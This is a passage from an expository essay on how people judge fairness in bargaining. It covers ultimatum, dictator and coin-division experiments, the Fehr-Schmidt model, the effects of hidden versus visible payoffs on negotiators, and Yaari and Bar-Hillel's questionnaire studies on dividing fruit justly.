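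Most of the evidence about α comes from the ultimatum game. One person, the proposer, proposes how to split a sum of money with another, the responder. Both get the proposed amounts if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

The game separates the two complaints well. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 is giving up that money to prevent an $8 to $2 split. The responder cannot be trying to get more money, because refusing pays nothing and there is no next round.

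Responders almost never refuse an offer of half the sum. Some refuse offers only slightly below half, and most refuse offers below about 30 percent. Proposers seem to expect this. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40 percent. Responders refused only 16 percent of offers, mainly because so few offers were low. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt tabulate, 71 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent.

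The formula turns a responder's α into a smallest acceptable offer. If the sum is 1 and the responder's share is s, the proposer keeps 1 − s, and the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is better than getting nothing if s − α(1 − 2s) is positive, which means that s must be more than α/(1 + 2α). Fehr and Schmidt chose a spread of weights that roughly matches the results of ultimatum experiments:

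| α | Assumed share of people | Smallest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Anything |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% |

With these weights, 10 percent of responders would refuse an offer of 40 percent, 40 percent would refuse an offer of 30 percent, and 70 percent would refuse an offer of 20 percent. In Ben's position, 60 percent of people would prefer the deal with three books to the even split, 30 percent would be indifferent, and 10 percent would prefer the even split. These figures depend on the assumption that people treat points in a negotiation over books and lamps as they treat cash in an ultimatum game. They are also meant to be approximate, since Fehr and Schmidt fitted four types of people to a wide range of experiments.

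How much people mind being ahead is harder to infer from this game, because a proposer who offers half may be fair-minded or may just fear a refusal. In the dictator game, the other person has to take whatever the proposer gives. Fehr and Schmidt report an experiment in which about 20 percent of people gave nothing, 20 percent gave half and 60 percent gave something in between. Their formula predicts that people with a β above 0.5 give half and people with a lower β give nothing, so it doesn't account for the 60 percent who gave something in between.

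They suggest fixing this by assuming that each further dollar of advantage bothers people more than the last, which would explain why someone might keep 70 percent but not 90. However, the satisfaction ratings in the 1989 study suggest that the first dollars of advantage bother people most. Perhaps people weigh an advantage differently when they create it themselves than when they rate one described in a questionnaire.

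#### Acceptance without approval

Refusals are good evidence that responders object to an offer, but responders may accept offers they think unfair. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière in which one proposer faced five responders. Each responder stated the smallest share they would accept, and one of those willing to take the offer was chosen at random. By the fifth round, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept a share of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15 percent.

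These people probably still minded unequal splits. In the ordinary game, refusing a bad offer makes the payoffs equal, at zero each. With five responders, a refusal accomplishes nothing if anyone else accepts, and the person who refuses gives up a chance at the money. Under the weights in the table, 83 percent of groups of five would include at least one person with an α of zero, who would accept anything. In such a group, even people with a high α have no reason to hold out.

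The pattern of offers and refusals in the ultimatum game doesn't by itself prove that responders care about the payoff gap. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2024) reproduces several features of the game with a model in which nobody compares payoffs between people. Each player in the model has a utility in mind and tolerates a shortfall of up to a fixed fraction of it. This is based on Weber's law, which holds that people notice a change in a weight or a sound only if it exceeds a certain fraction of the original. However, the model is scale-invariant, meaning that its predictions stay the same if all of one player's utilities are multiplied by the same positive number. When people bargained over poker chips and lottery tickets and could see what these were worth to each side, their behavior was not scale-invariant.

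### Larger stakes

In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the total amount of money being divided doesn't affect which shares people refuse. Multiplying every payoff by a hundred also multiplies every utility by a hundred, so a person who refuses $2 out of $10 should also refuse $200 out of $1,000, though few people would expect that.

For a long time, experiments couldn't show whether higher stakes make responders less likely to refuse a low share, because proposers made so few low offers. When Cameron ran the game in Indonesia for 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income for the participants, 57 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the money and only 5 percent were below a fifth. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues used a design that produced many low offers, with much larger stakes than earlier experiments. Responders were less likely to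 refuse the same percentage when the stakes were high. Oosterbeek and his co-authors also found fewer refusals when there was more money to divide.

The evidence on offers is more mixed. In the same meta-analysis, proposers offered a smaller share of larger sums. But a later meta-analysis, *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019), found that stakes had almost no effect on ultimatum offers (0.02 standard deviations) and slightly reduced what people gave in the dictator game (0.15). Proposers may not trust responders to be more lenient when a lot of money is at stake, or may not want to risk losing it.

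The later meta-analysis doesn't show that stakes have no effect on people's reactions to unfairness, because it covers offers, which depend on what proposers think is wise or decent, rather than responders' refusals. Responders refuse less often at high stakes, but that doesn't show that they find the offers fairer. Refusing a fifth of $10 costs them only $2, while refusing a fifth of $1,000 costs $200. A responder who accepts the $200 may be just as indignant as one who refuses the $2, but less willing to give up the money.

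### Half the money in worse coins

In all these games, a responder who is behind also has less money than an equal split would give. Three later experiments kept the money at exactly half and varied the coins. Participants believed another person had made the offer, but the experimenters had set it in advance.

At a European university, students could divide €8, consisting of 400 one-cent coins and two €2 coins. When the proposer offered all the cents and kept the €2 coins, 25 percent of responders refused. When both sides would get the same mixture, 3 percent refused, and nobody refused the €2 coins. Students at an Australian university divided $20:

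| Responder's $10 | Proposer's $10 | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5-cent coins | $2 coins | 32% |
| 5-cent coins | 5-cent coins | 2% |
| $2 coins | $2 coins | 0% |

Responders who refused a heap of small coins objected to getting the worse half, not to the nuisance of the coins. They almost always accepted 200 five-cent coins if the proposer had to take the same. On a seven-point scale, responders also rated the proposer who kept the better coins as more offensive or aggressive (3.4, compared with about 1.5 in the other two conditions).

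These responders were not satisfied with equal money, even though most pairs in the chip experiments preferred that standard. Both findings fit a concern for similar utility, since cents are worth slightly less than their face value to anyone who has to carry them. They also fit a concern about manners, because a proposer who chose not to share the good coins shows something about how he or she regards the other person.

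To separate the two, the experimenters offered 908 people in the Netherlands, Belgium and France €8 in one-cent coins while the other person would get €8 in €2 coins. Some participants believed the other person had proposed this, and others believed a computer had picked it at random. Seventeen percent refused the person's offer, and 10 percent refused the computer's. On a seven-point scale, the average fairness rating was 5.0 for the person's offer and 5.3 for the computer's.

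The payoffs were identical in both cases, so no formula that contains only payoffs can explain the difference. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that intentions matter and say they left them out to keep their model manageable. But people still refused the computer's offer more often than participants in the earlier experiments refused equal mixtures of coins, which was 2 or 3 percent of the time. Some people therefore seem to object to being worse off than the other person even when nobody is to blame. The comparison is between different groups of participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The computer also only chose offers at random, so the result is weak evidence of how people would treat software that bargains for someone.

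Refusing lost participants very little money, because the experimenters carried out only ten decisions in each experiment. A participant in the last one who turned down €8 gave up an expected 9 cents. More people would presumably accept the worse coins if the money were certain. Even so, average fairness ratings were well above the middle of the scale, and at least two thirds of responders in every experiment accepted the worse coins.

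### Satisfaction with the same deal

Someone can also be unhappy with a deal without thinking it unfair. Novemsky and Schweitzer (2004), in *What makes negotiators happy*, asked people to imagine buying an old coin for $80 when they would have paid up to $110, so the buyer's gain was always $30. In one experiment, 155 students also learned the lowest price the seller would have taken, and some learned that a friend had paid $100 for a similar coin. The students rated their satisfaction from 1 to 9.

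| Seller's lowest price | Seller's gain | Friend not mentioned | Friend paid $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| $70 | $10 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| $50 | $30 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Buyers were least satisfied with the deal in which both sides gained $30, the fair outcome under the equal-gains rule. They were probably thinking about the $30 they could have saved by bargaining harder. In another experiment, with 265 people at a railway station, buyers who learned nothing about the seller's lowest price reported average satisfaction of 5.7. The average was 4.7 among those who learned that the seller had gained only $10, and 3.1 among those who learned that the seller had gained $50. Satisfaction thus tended to be lower even when buyers learned that they had taken most of the gain, though the evidence for that drop, from 5.7 to 4.7, is weak.

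These buyers liked being ahead, while Loewenstein's participants mildly disliked it. The difference may come from the setting, because in the 1989 study, feelings about being ahead depended heavily on the kind of dispute and the relationship. Few people feel guilty about getting a bargain from a stranger at an antique show. A buyer who learns the seller's lowest price also learns both how much less she could have paid and how large the payoff gap is, and a satisfaction rating can't separate her reactions to the two. Novemsky and Schweitzer did not ask whether the price was fair, and a buyer who wishes she had paid $50 might still have called $80 fair.

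#### Comparison with other people's deals

The friend's price did not affect how the buyer and seller divided their gain, yet it changed the ratings considerably. The effect also appeared in real negotiations. Students bargained in pairs over a used truck, with prices between $3,500 and $5,500. Afterwards, the experimenter let the whole group hear the price one pair had agreed on. Buyers were more satisfied with their own deal if they heard $5,500 than if they heard $4,500, while sellers were more satisfied if they heard $4,500.

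Another group of students did the same exercise without hearing anyone else's price. The best predictor of their satisfaction was how well they thought they had done compared with others in their role. This belief accounted for 23 percent of the variation in buyers' satisfaction, while the price they had paid accounted for about 1 percent. Satisfaction may partly cause the belief, since people who feel good about a deal may assume that others did worse. Buyers were also happier when they paid less than they had expected, and sellers were less happy when they thought the buyer had gained a lot.

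People care less about other people's deals when they have information about what the goods are worth. When 202 airport passengers imagined buying the coin, their average satisfaction was 5.9 if a friend had paid more and 3.3 if the friend had paid less. The difference shrank to 1.6 points if an expert had valued the coin at $120, and was too small to detect if the expert had valued it at $45. This fits Hsee's explanation of the reversals, that people rely on comparisons when they cannot tell whether an amount is good.

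#### Goals

People's goals affect how much weight they give to the payoff gap. In another experiment, 69 participants imagined negotiating a job with the manager of a restaurant chain. Half were told to get the best deal for both sides, and half to get the best deal for themselves. They then rated their satisfaction with 48 pairs of payoffs. Satisfaction rose in both groups as the participant's lead over the manager grew, but about one and a half times as fast in the group told to focus on themselves. As the total payoff grew, satisfaction rose about three times as fast in the group told to consider both sides.

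The participants also judged whether the manager would want to negotiate with them again. The more satisfied they were with an outcome, the less likely they thought this was. They evidently realised that the deals they liked best might appeal less to the manager, although there was no real manager to confirm this.

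## Negotiating with and without sight of the other side's score

People who rate a described settlement can see both sides' payoffs, but most negotiators know only what a deal is worth to themselves. If people dislike a payoff gap, hiding it should change how they bargain and how they feel about the result. Researchers can test this by giving negotiators a score for every possible deal and controlling who sees whose scores.

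The method suits negotiations over several issues. The experimenter assigns each party points for every option on each issue, and a party's score for a deal is the sum of its points for the options in that deal. Suppose Ana and Ben are planning a trip and have to agree on where to go and for how long. Ana gets 60 points for Rome or 30 for Oslo, plus 40 for seven days or 10 for three. Ben gets 10 for Rome or 30 for Oslo, plus 20 for seven days or 70 for three.

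| Deal | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, seven days | 100 | 30 |
| Rome, three days | 70 | 80 |
| Oslo, seven days | 70 | 50 |
| Oslo, three days | 40 | 100 |

If Ana first proposes a week in Rome and then has to give something up, either shortening the trip or changing the city would lower her score by 30 points. Shortening the trip would raise Ben's score by 50 points, but changing the city would raise it by only 20. If she can see both scores, it is obvious that shortening the trip is the better concession, but if she sees only her own, she has to work that out from what Ben says and offers.

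Equal shares is hard to apply here because a choice like Rome can't be divided. Ana and Ben could split the issues equally, with each deciding one, but both of the middle deals in the table do that, and one gives Ben 30 more points than the other without lowering Ana's score. In negotiations like this, people who want an equal outcome have to compare scores or a substitute for them.

### Planning the same kind of trip twice

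In *Effect of Awareness of Other Side’s Gain on Negotiation Outcome, Emotion, Argument* (2021), Güngör, Çakan and colleagues had 24 students at Özyeğin University in Istanbul plan a trip in pairs. Each pair had to agree on a destination, duration, budget and type of entertainment, which gave 320 possible deals. Each student negotiated twice, with a new set of scores each time. In one session, students saw only their own score for each offer, and in the other they also saw their partner's. Half of them started with the session in which they saw only their own.

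The partners took turns making offers on a computer for up to 20 minutes, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. They could add an argument and one of five mood labels to an offer. The most successful students won coffee gift cards.

Of the 24 sessions, 23 ended in agreement. A third of the students scored higher when they could see both scores, 46 percent scored higher when they could not, and the rest scored the same. The difference in scores was not significant. The paper gives a p-value of 0.16, but the F statistic printed beside it (0.48) implies one of about 0.5.

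The figures for joint gains, the sum of the two scores, are also inconsistent. In their analysis, Güngör and colleagues report that the sum was higher with visible scores in 50 percent of negotiations and higher with hidden scores in 33 percent. In their introduction, they report that 67 percent did at least as well with visible scores, which fits if the remaining 17 percent were ties. But in their conclusion, they give 62 percent as the proportion that did better with visible scores, which is not a whole number of negotiations because there were only twelve sessions of each kind. If the analysis is right, six pairs did better with visible scores and four with hidden ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

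### Stronger displeasure, but not more of it

The students' mood labels are the most interesting result for judgements of fairness. The table gives the average percentage of each label.

| Mood | Scores hidden | Scores visible |
|---|---|---|
| Very pleasant | 1% | 1% |
| Pleasant | 9% | 10% |
| Neutral | 63% | 59% |
| Unpleasant | 24% | 18% |
| Frustrated | 4% | 11% |

Negative moods made up a similar share of the labels whether scores were hidden (28 percent) or visible (29 percent), but frustration accounted for a larger share of the negative moods when scores were visible.

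Güngör and colleagues suggest that a low score displeases people whatever the other side gets, while a gap between the scores can anger them only if they can see it. Some students wrote in a questionnaire that unfair offers had frustrated them, but only those who could see the other side's score could tell how unequal an offer was. Among students who could not see it, those who ended with fewer points had expressed more frustration (a correlation of −0.61), which fits the suggestion about low scores.

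This reading is plausible and agrees with the coin experiments in *Fairness is based on quality not just quantity*, where people refused the same small coins more often if the other person got better ones. But the evidence from Istanbul is thin. None of the differences in mood was significant. One student chose "frustrated" every time in the session with visible scores, and without that student the average would have been about 7 percent instead of 11. The correlation is just as fragile, because only four students expressed any frustration with hidden scores.

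Even a reliable rise in frustration could have more than one cause. A partner who knows that an offer gives you 30 points has chosen to give you 30, but if scores are hidden, the same offer could be an honest mistake. Visible scores therefore reveal something about intentions as well as the gap between the scores, and a mood label can't show how much each contributed to the frustration.

### Higher bids and more threats

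Güngör and colleagues also classified how the students bargained, calling them highly assertive if most of their offers were worth at least 68 points to themselves. When the other side's score was hidden, 79 percent of students were highly assertive, compared with 96 percent when it was visible.

The study measured cooperativeness by comparing each new offer with the same student's previous one. A change counted as cooperative if it raised the partner's score, and as uncooperative if it lowered the partner's score or left both scores the same. Students with more changes of the first kind were classed as cooperative. Highly assertive students were labelled "collaborating" if they were also cooperative and "competing" if they were not.

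When students could see their partner's score, competition and collaboration increased by the same amount, although the paper emphasises that some students competed more. Its classifications of individual students show that the number competing rose from 10 to 12 and the number collaborating from 9 to 11. Five students switched from collaborating to competing, and five switched the other way. The number who made mostly modest offers fell from five to one.

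The measure of cooperativeness also means something different in the two sessions. If Ana replaces a week in Oslo with three days in Rome, her own score stays at 70 and Ben gains 30 points. This is a deliberate favour if she can see Ben's score, but it may be a guess if she can't. If she made the reverse change with scores hidden, she would look uncooperative even though she didn't know it would lower Ben's score.

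The arguments changed too. When students saw only their own scores, they more often explained an offer in terms of their own wishes, for example by saying that they had already visited a place and disliked it. When they saw both scores, they gave more reasons that concerned both people. They also made six threats instead of three, mostly near the end, and offered two rewards instead of none. These are small numbers out of 67 arguments in the sessions with hidden scores and 56 in the others. Still, people can more easily appeal to both sides' interests when they see both scores, just as Roth and Malouf's lottery-ticket players could demand equal money only when they knew both prizes.

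In an earlier experiment by Stuhlmacher and Champagne, people who saw detailed payoffs for both sides conceded more, according to *The Effect of Appearance of Virtual Agents in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Türkgeldi, Özden and Aydoğan, 2022). The participants played job applicants and negotiated salary, medical cover and other conditions with a computer program. The students in Istanbul held out for more, perhaps because they faced another person who could see their scores and answer a high bid with another one. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in so many other respects.

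### Asking negotiators what they mean by fair

After both sessions, the students in Istanbul reported what they had taken into account. All but one had considered their own score, and most had considered fairness. About 71 percent had considered their partner's arguments, and only a few had paid attention to emotions.

Güngör and colleagues do not report what the students meant by fairness. The students could have meant similar scores, equal concessions, or each person getting their way on two of the four issues. When the other side's score was hidden, they could not check whether a deal gave both sides similar utility, so those who cared about fairness must have relied on a guess or some other sign.

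Pham and colleagues came closer to asking directly when they had students choose a rule before dividing a pot of money. More students chose equal gain than equal division. But they all wanted money, and the rules differed only in how they treated unequal contributions, so the experiment does not show what the students would have chosen if one had cared about the destination and the other about the length of the trip. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask negotiators which of two deals is fairer, one with equal quantities and unequal scores or one with similar scores and unequal quantities. The answer might also depend on whether the scores were visible, since a count of items is much easier to trust than a partner's account of their own preferences.

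### Guessing the other side's payoff

Negotiators who cannot see the other side's payoff usually guess that it is about the same as their own. Researchers asked people to estimate the other person's payoff after a role-played negotiation, then compared the estimates with two assumptions. The fixed-pie assumption is that every point for one side comes at the other's expense, and the equal-payoffs assumption is that both sides have done equally well. For example, a deal for three days in Rome gives Ana 70 points and Ben 80. If Ana thinks there were 100 points to divide, she would estimate Ben's payoff at 30 under the fixed-pie assumption and 70 under the equal-payoffs assumption.

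Only a minority of participants gave estimates of the other side's payoff that fitted a fixed pie, where one person's gain is the other's loss. Equal payoffs generally described the estimates better, even in negotiations where the pie really was fixed. People who estimated the other side's payoff more accurately did not do noticeably better for themselves.

This seems to conflict with the common finding that negotiators treat bargaining as a contest over a fixed sum. A further experiment suggests that people hold both beliefs at once. Participants treated the negotiation as a fixed pie when they estimated the other side's payoffs for a range of hypothetical contracts, but they believed the contract they had agreed to was worth roughly the same to both sides.

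People who assume their deal is equal have little reason to call it unfair. Ana may want similar utility and still accept a week in Rome as fair, because she can see her own 100 points but not Ben's 30. Ben may be disappointed with 30 points without feeling cheated if he supposes that Ana also had to give a lot up. So when two people who cannot see each other's scores both call a deal fair, they may share a standard of fairness that the deal does not meet.

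The belief in equal payoffs may be partly self-serving, since people don't like to think they exploited someone or lost badly. It may also just be the natural answer for someone with no information. Either way, it should be easiest to hold when nothing on the screen contradicts it.

### Offers that hide behind a small surplus

When one side knows that the other cannot see the gap, it can take advantage of this. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, studied this with 374 participants at two American universities. They framed the ultimatum game as a sale in which the buyer proposed a price and the seller responded. The good was worth 70 or 90 units to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30 units to supply, with each possibility equally likely.

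Buyers always knew their own value and sellers their own cost. The experimenters varied whether each also knew the other's cost or value, and everyone knew who had been informed. Participants played 30 rounds with changing partners and received 50 cents for each unit they earned in one randomly chosen round.

The table covers the last ten rounds. The figures for the buyer, the seller and the gap are percentages of the surplus, which is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The gap is how much more the buyer earned than the seller, and it counts as zero if the seller refused or earned more.

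| Who knew both numbers | Buyer | Seller | Gap | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.2% | 39.0% | 10.2% | 11.8% |
| Only the seller | 53.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Only the buyer | 54.9% | 34.5% | 20.6% | 10.6% |
| Neither | 54.2% | 31.9% | 25.0% | 13.9% |

The gap doubled when one side lacked information and was about two and a half times as large when both did. Refusals hardly changed.

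Much of the increase came from buyers who valued the good at 90. If the seller's cost is 10 and the buyer's value is 70, a price of 40 splits the surplus equally, giving each side 30. If the buyer's value is 90 instead, the same price gives the buyer 50 and the seller 30. A seller who does not know the buyer's value cannot tell these cases apart. Among buyers who knew the seller's cost, those with a value of 90 offered almost 7 units less when the seller could not see their value, which made their offers similar to those of buyers with a value of 70. Huang and colleagues describe them as masquerading as low-value buyers.

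After the last round, the experimenters paid uninformed sellers to estimate as accurately as they could how likely it was that each offer had come from a low-value buyer. For fairly low offers, their estimates were well above the true rate. Huang and colleagues think sellers may have wanted to believe they were being treated fairly, since someone who dislikes inequality can then take the money with a clear conscience. But sellers could also have made this mistake by not thinking hard enough about what a high-value buyer would do.

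Hiding the seller's cost from the buyer also widened the gap, even when the seller could see everything. Uninformed buyers seem to have bargained as though the seller's cost were 10. To a buyer with a value of 90, a price of 50 would then seem to give each side 40 units, but a seller whose cost is really 30 would earn only 20.

Sellers appear to forgive such offers when the buyer lacked the information to make a better one. Sellers with a cost of 30 who did not know the buyer's value were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer if the buyer did not know their cost. This was the clearest difference in acceptance rates, which were similar in most other comparisons. A simple version of the Fehr-Schmidt model predicted the effects of information poorly.

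Sellers earned more when they could see the buyer's value, whether or not the buyer could see the seller's cost. Buyers never gained from seeing the seller's cost, and it reduced their earnings when the seller was also informed, perhaps because buyers find it harder to accept an offer that both sides know is unfair.

In this game, a unit was worth 50 cents to everyone, so equal money was also the obvious measure of similar utility. The results therefore show how much people act on a standard they can check, but not which of the two standards they prefer. Uninformed sellers never learned the buyer's value, even afterwards. If a seller had found out that a price of 40 left the buyer with 50, they might well have thought the deal less fair.

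### Fair terms without a visible score

Negotiators who can't see each other's scores can still compare each other's offers. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, ran an experiment on bargaining over several issues with incomplete information. Successful pairs developed a convention of alternating offers that each met the other side's latest demand halfway.

Meeting halfway equalises the two sides' concessions but not their gains. If a seller with a cost of 10 asks for 80 and a buyer with a value of 90 offers 40, the halfway price is 60, so the seller earns 50 and the buyer 30. Whoever opens with the more extreme demand does better, and neither side can see by how much. Still, each side can check whether the other is following the convention.

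Negotiators can also reveal the information to someone other than the opponent. Yang and Nyarko (2026) explain in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that negotiators hide their interests because both sides share the benefits of openness, while only the person who opens up risks exploitation. A buyer who admits to an urgent deadline gives the seller a reason to hold out for more money. Once they have fixed the price, the seller can no longer use the deadline against the buyer, and may turn out to want a quick sale too.

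Yang and Nyarko tested this with 344 people recruited online, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the conditions, the first agreement was final. In the other half, a language model then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. Pairs accepted the revision 87 percent of the time. The revision rarely changed the price and usually added terms the parties had not thought of.

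People in the pairs with the language model were more satisfied with their final agreement, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, and rated it as fairer. They had no scores to compare, so a smaller visible gap cannot explain the higher ratings. They may have judged the deal fairer because it gave them more, because someone had listened to them, or because the new terms came from a neutral party rather than an opponent. They also knew that the other side had chosen the new deal when it could have kept the old one, which is some evidence that both had gained, though not that they had gained equally.

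## What onlookers and users of division software call fair

People who call their own deal fair may be defending it because they helped to make it, and self-serving bias leads each side to favour the standard that gives it more. An onlooker who divides goods between two strangers has no share to protect. In a questionnaire, researchers can also explain why the goods are worth more to one person than to the other, which they did not do in the bargaining experiments. When an experimenter makes a chip worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to another, the difference has no cause that anyone could sympathise with or resent.

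### Grapefruit and avocados

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, put a series of such questions to young people, mostly applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. In one, two men, Jones and Smith, have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and none from an avocado. Smith's body gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. Both men know this, want as much of the vitamin as possible, don't care about taste, and can't trade afterwards. The 163 respondents chose the most just of five divisions, and could see how much vitamin each division gave each man.

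| Jones | Smith | Vitamin for Jones | Vitamin for Smith | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 mg | 600 mg | 8% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 mg | 900 mg | 0% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 mg | 800 mg | 82% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 mg | 750 mg | 8% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 mg | 600 mg | 2% |

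Giving each man half of each fruit benefits them equally, but it wastes the six avocados that Jones cannot use. An efficient division gives Smith all the avocados, from which he absorbs 600 milligrams. Each grapefruit provides 100 milligrams to Jones but only 50 to Smith, so if Jones gets eight grapefruit and Smith gets four, each man absorbs 800 milligrams in total. Most respondents chose that division, although giving Jones all the grapefruit would have raised the combined total from 1,600 milligrams to 1,800.

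The same division also gives each man two thirds of the 1,200 milligrams he would get from all the fruit, so it is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as well as the maximin deal. To separate the two rules, Yaari and Bar-Hillel told another 146 people that Smith's body gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still gives Jones 8 grapefruit, which leaves each man with two thirds of his maximum, 800 milligrams for Jones and 320 for Smith. Jones must now get only 4 grapefruit for the men to benefit equally, at 400 milligrams per man. Again 82 percent chose equal benefit, and 7 percent chose to give Jones 8. The onlookers' choices violated scale invariance at least as clearly as those of the students who bargained over poker chips.

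They also accepted equality when Jones lost five milligrams for every one that Smith gained, since each grapefruit gives Jones 100 milligrams and Smith 20. In a third version, Smith's body gets only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, so Jones loses eleven for every one that Smith gains. For both to get about 200 milligrams, Jones can have only 2 grapefruit. Only 38 percent of 52 respondents chose this division. Another 27 percent gave Jones 6 grapefruit and Smith everything else, which leaves them with 600 and 164 milligrams, and 17 percent gave each man half of each kind of fruit. Yaari and Bar-Hillel expected support for equal benefit to disappear if Smith's body became even less efficient.

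### Need, taste and belief

Other respondents saw the same numbers with a different explanation. In the taste version, Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith likes both equally and would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The two men are in the same tax bracket. In the belief version, nobody knows how much of the vitamin the fruits contain. Jones is convinced that a grapefruit has 100 milligrams and an avocado none, and Smith is convinced that each has 50.

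The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each division. Except in the first row, Smith gets all the avocados and the remaining grapefruit. The number in each heading is Smith's value for one fruit, in milligrams or cents. A dash marks a division that was not on the list.

| Jones gets | Need, 50 | Taste, 50 | Belief, 50 | Need, 20 | Taste, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each fruit | 8% | 9% | 34% | 4% | 12% |
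| 4 grapefruit | – | – | – | 82% | 6% |
| 6 grapefruit | 0% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| 8 grapefruit | 82% | 28% | 51% | 7% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruit | 8% | 24% | 4% | – | – |
| 12 grapefruit | 2% | 35% | 7% | 3% | 47% |

The last two columns show the sharpest contrast. When Smith's body absorbed little of the vitamin, 82 percent of respondents gave him enough extra fruit to benefit as much as Jones. When he merely liked fruit less, 6 percent did so, and almost half gave Jones all the grapefruit.

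Welfarism, the view that a division should be judged only by the utilities it produces, has to treat these cases alike. Gaertner (2011), in *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time*, reads the results as strong evidence against it. A natural explanation is that people equalise utility only when they accept that the reason for the difference gives one person a claim on the other. Smith's poor metabolism is a misfortune that Jones can reasonably help to make up for, but a weak liking for fruit gives Smith no obvious right to more of it.

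However, the taste version may not show that people refuse to equalise well-being. If Smith would pay only 20 cents for a pound of grapefruit, he may be content without any. A respondent who wanted both men to be equally well off might still give Jones the grapefruit, taking the low figure as a sign that Smith doesn't care much about grapefruit rather than that he is badly off. Equal benefit may also have been harder to see in the taste questions, because the questionnaire gave vitamin amounts beside each option and Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention no equivalent for taste.

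The most popular answer in the taste version was to give Jones the grapefruit and Smith the avocados. This produces the greatest total benefit, but it also gives each man 12 pieces of fruit, so some respondents may have chosen it because the numbers were equal. *Biases in choices about fairness* describes research on an "equality heuristic", a tendency to favour equal outcomes even when the framing changes what "equal" refers to. Counting can't fully explain the answers, since hardly anyone chose 12 pieces each when the men needed vitamins. But respondents who no longer saw a reason to equalise benefit may have equalised the number of pieces instead.

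About a quarter of respondents in each taste version gave Jones 8 grapefruit. When Smith's value is 20 cents, this division gives both men the same normalised score, 67 out of 100. So a minority may have considered it fair to satisfy both men's tastes to the same degree, without compensating Smith for having milder ones. Others may have chosen it as a compromise between 6 grapefruit and 12. The second taste version also left out the option of 9 grapefruit, which 24 percent had chosen in the first, and this could explain part of the rise in support for giving Jones all 12.

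#### Should a mistaken belief count?

One could argue that the belief version has an obvious answer. The fruits contain the same amount of vitamin for both men, so nothing justifies treating Jones and Smith differently, and each should get half of each fruit. A third of respondents chose this. Yaari and Bar-Hillel raise the objection that someone would have to force this division on the two men, who would both rather have Smith take all the avocados and Jones take 9 grapefruit. They reply that Jones believes this trade would cut Smith's vitamin from 600 milligrams to 300, so a conscientious Jones should refuse it. But it isn't clear that Jones has any duty to protect Smith from a belief Jones considers foolish.

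Half of the respondents instead chose 8 grapefruit for Jones, which gives each man 800 milligrams according to his own belief. The two figures can't both be right, so their equality means very little. Even so, more than half of 44 economists and economics graduate students gave the same answer after having several weeks to think about it. Matching numbers can seemingly make a division look fair even when they don't measure the same thing.

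Yaari and Bar-Hillel removed the complication about force by asking about an inheritance. An estate is worth $1,000, but one brother is sure it is worth $1,200 and the other is sure it is worth $800. They don't speak to each other, so neither will learn what the other gets. Giving the first brother $600 and the second $400 lets each believe he has received half. Of 62 respondents, 52 percent preferred to give each brother $500, and 48 percent preferred the $600 and $400 division. Most of the respondents had studied economics at graduate level, so their answers are only roughly comparable with the applicants' answers about fruit.

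#### The same utilities from different needs

Even when the question was about needs, people's choices did not depend only on how much each man could benefit. In another question, grapefruit contain only vitamin F and avocados only vitamin G. Jones needs F, but his body uses up half a milligram of G for every milligram of F it absorbs. Smith needs only G. The possible pairs of benefits for the two men are the same as in the original question, yet only 37 percent of 110 respondents chose 800 milligrams each. Another 38 percent chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, which 2 percent had chosen in the original question.

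The way the fruit is divided suggests why. To reach 1,200 and 600, Jones takes all the grapefruit, which Smith cannot use, and each man takes 6 avocados, so the only contested good is split equally. To reach 800 each, Smith needs 8 avocados. That leaves Jones with 4, enough to absorb the vitamin from only 8 grapefruit, and the other 4 grapefruit are of no use to either man. Some respondents evidently considered how each good was divided, which a pair of utility numbers doesn't show. The options for this question also left out one of the original five by mistake, but only 8 percent had chosen that one.

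### How well the answers hold up

The pattern was stable for a few years. Yaari and Bar-Hillel repeated questions in Israel and the United States between 1978 and 1981, including with economists, and usually got very similar answers. Gaertner knew of no attempt to repeat them over a longer period. His own surveys at the University of Osnabrück give some reason to doubt that such judgements are permanent, because students' answers to two questions changed significantly between 1989 and 2003. One question asked whether money should help a disabled person with basic daily skills or pay for an intelligent child's education, and then whether the answer changed as more children would benefit. In 1989, 92 percent supported the disabled person at first, and 72 percent did so in every version.

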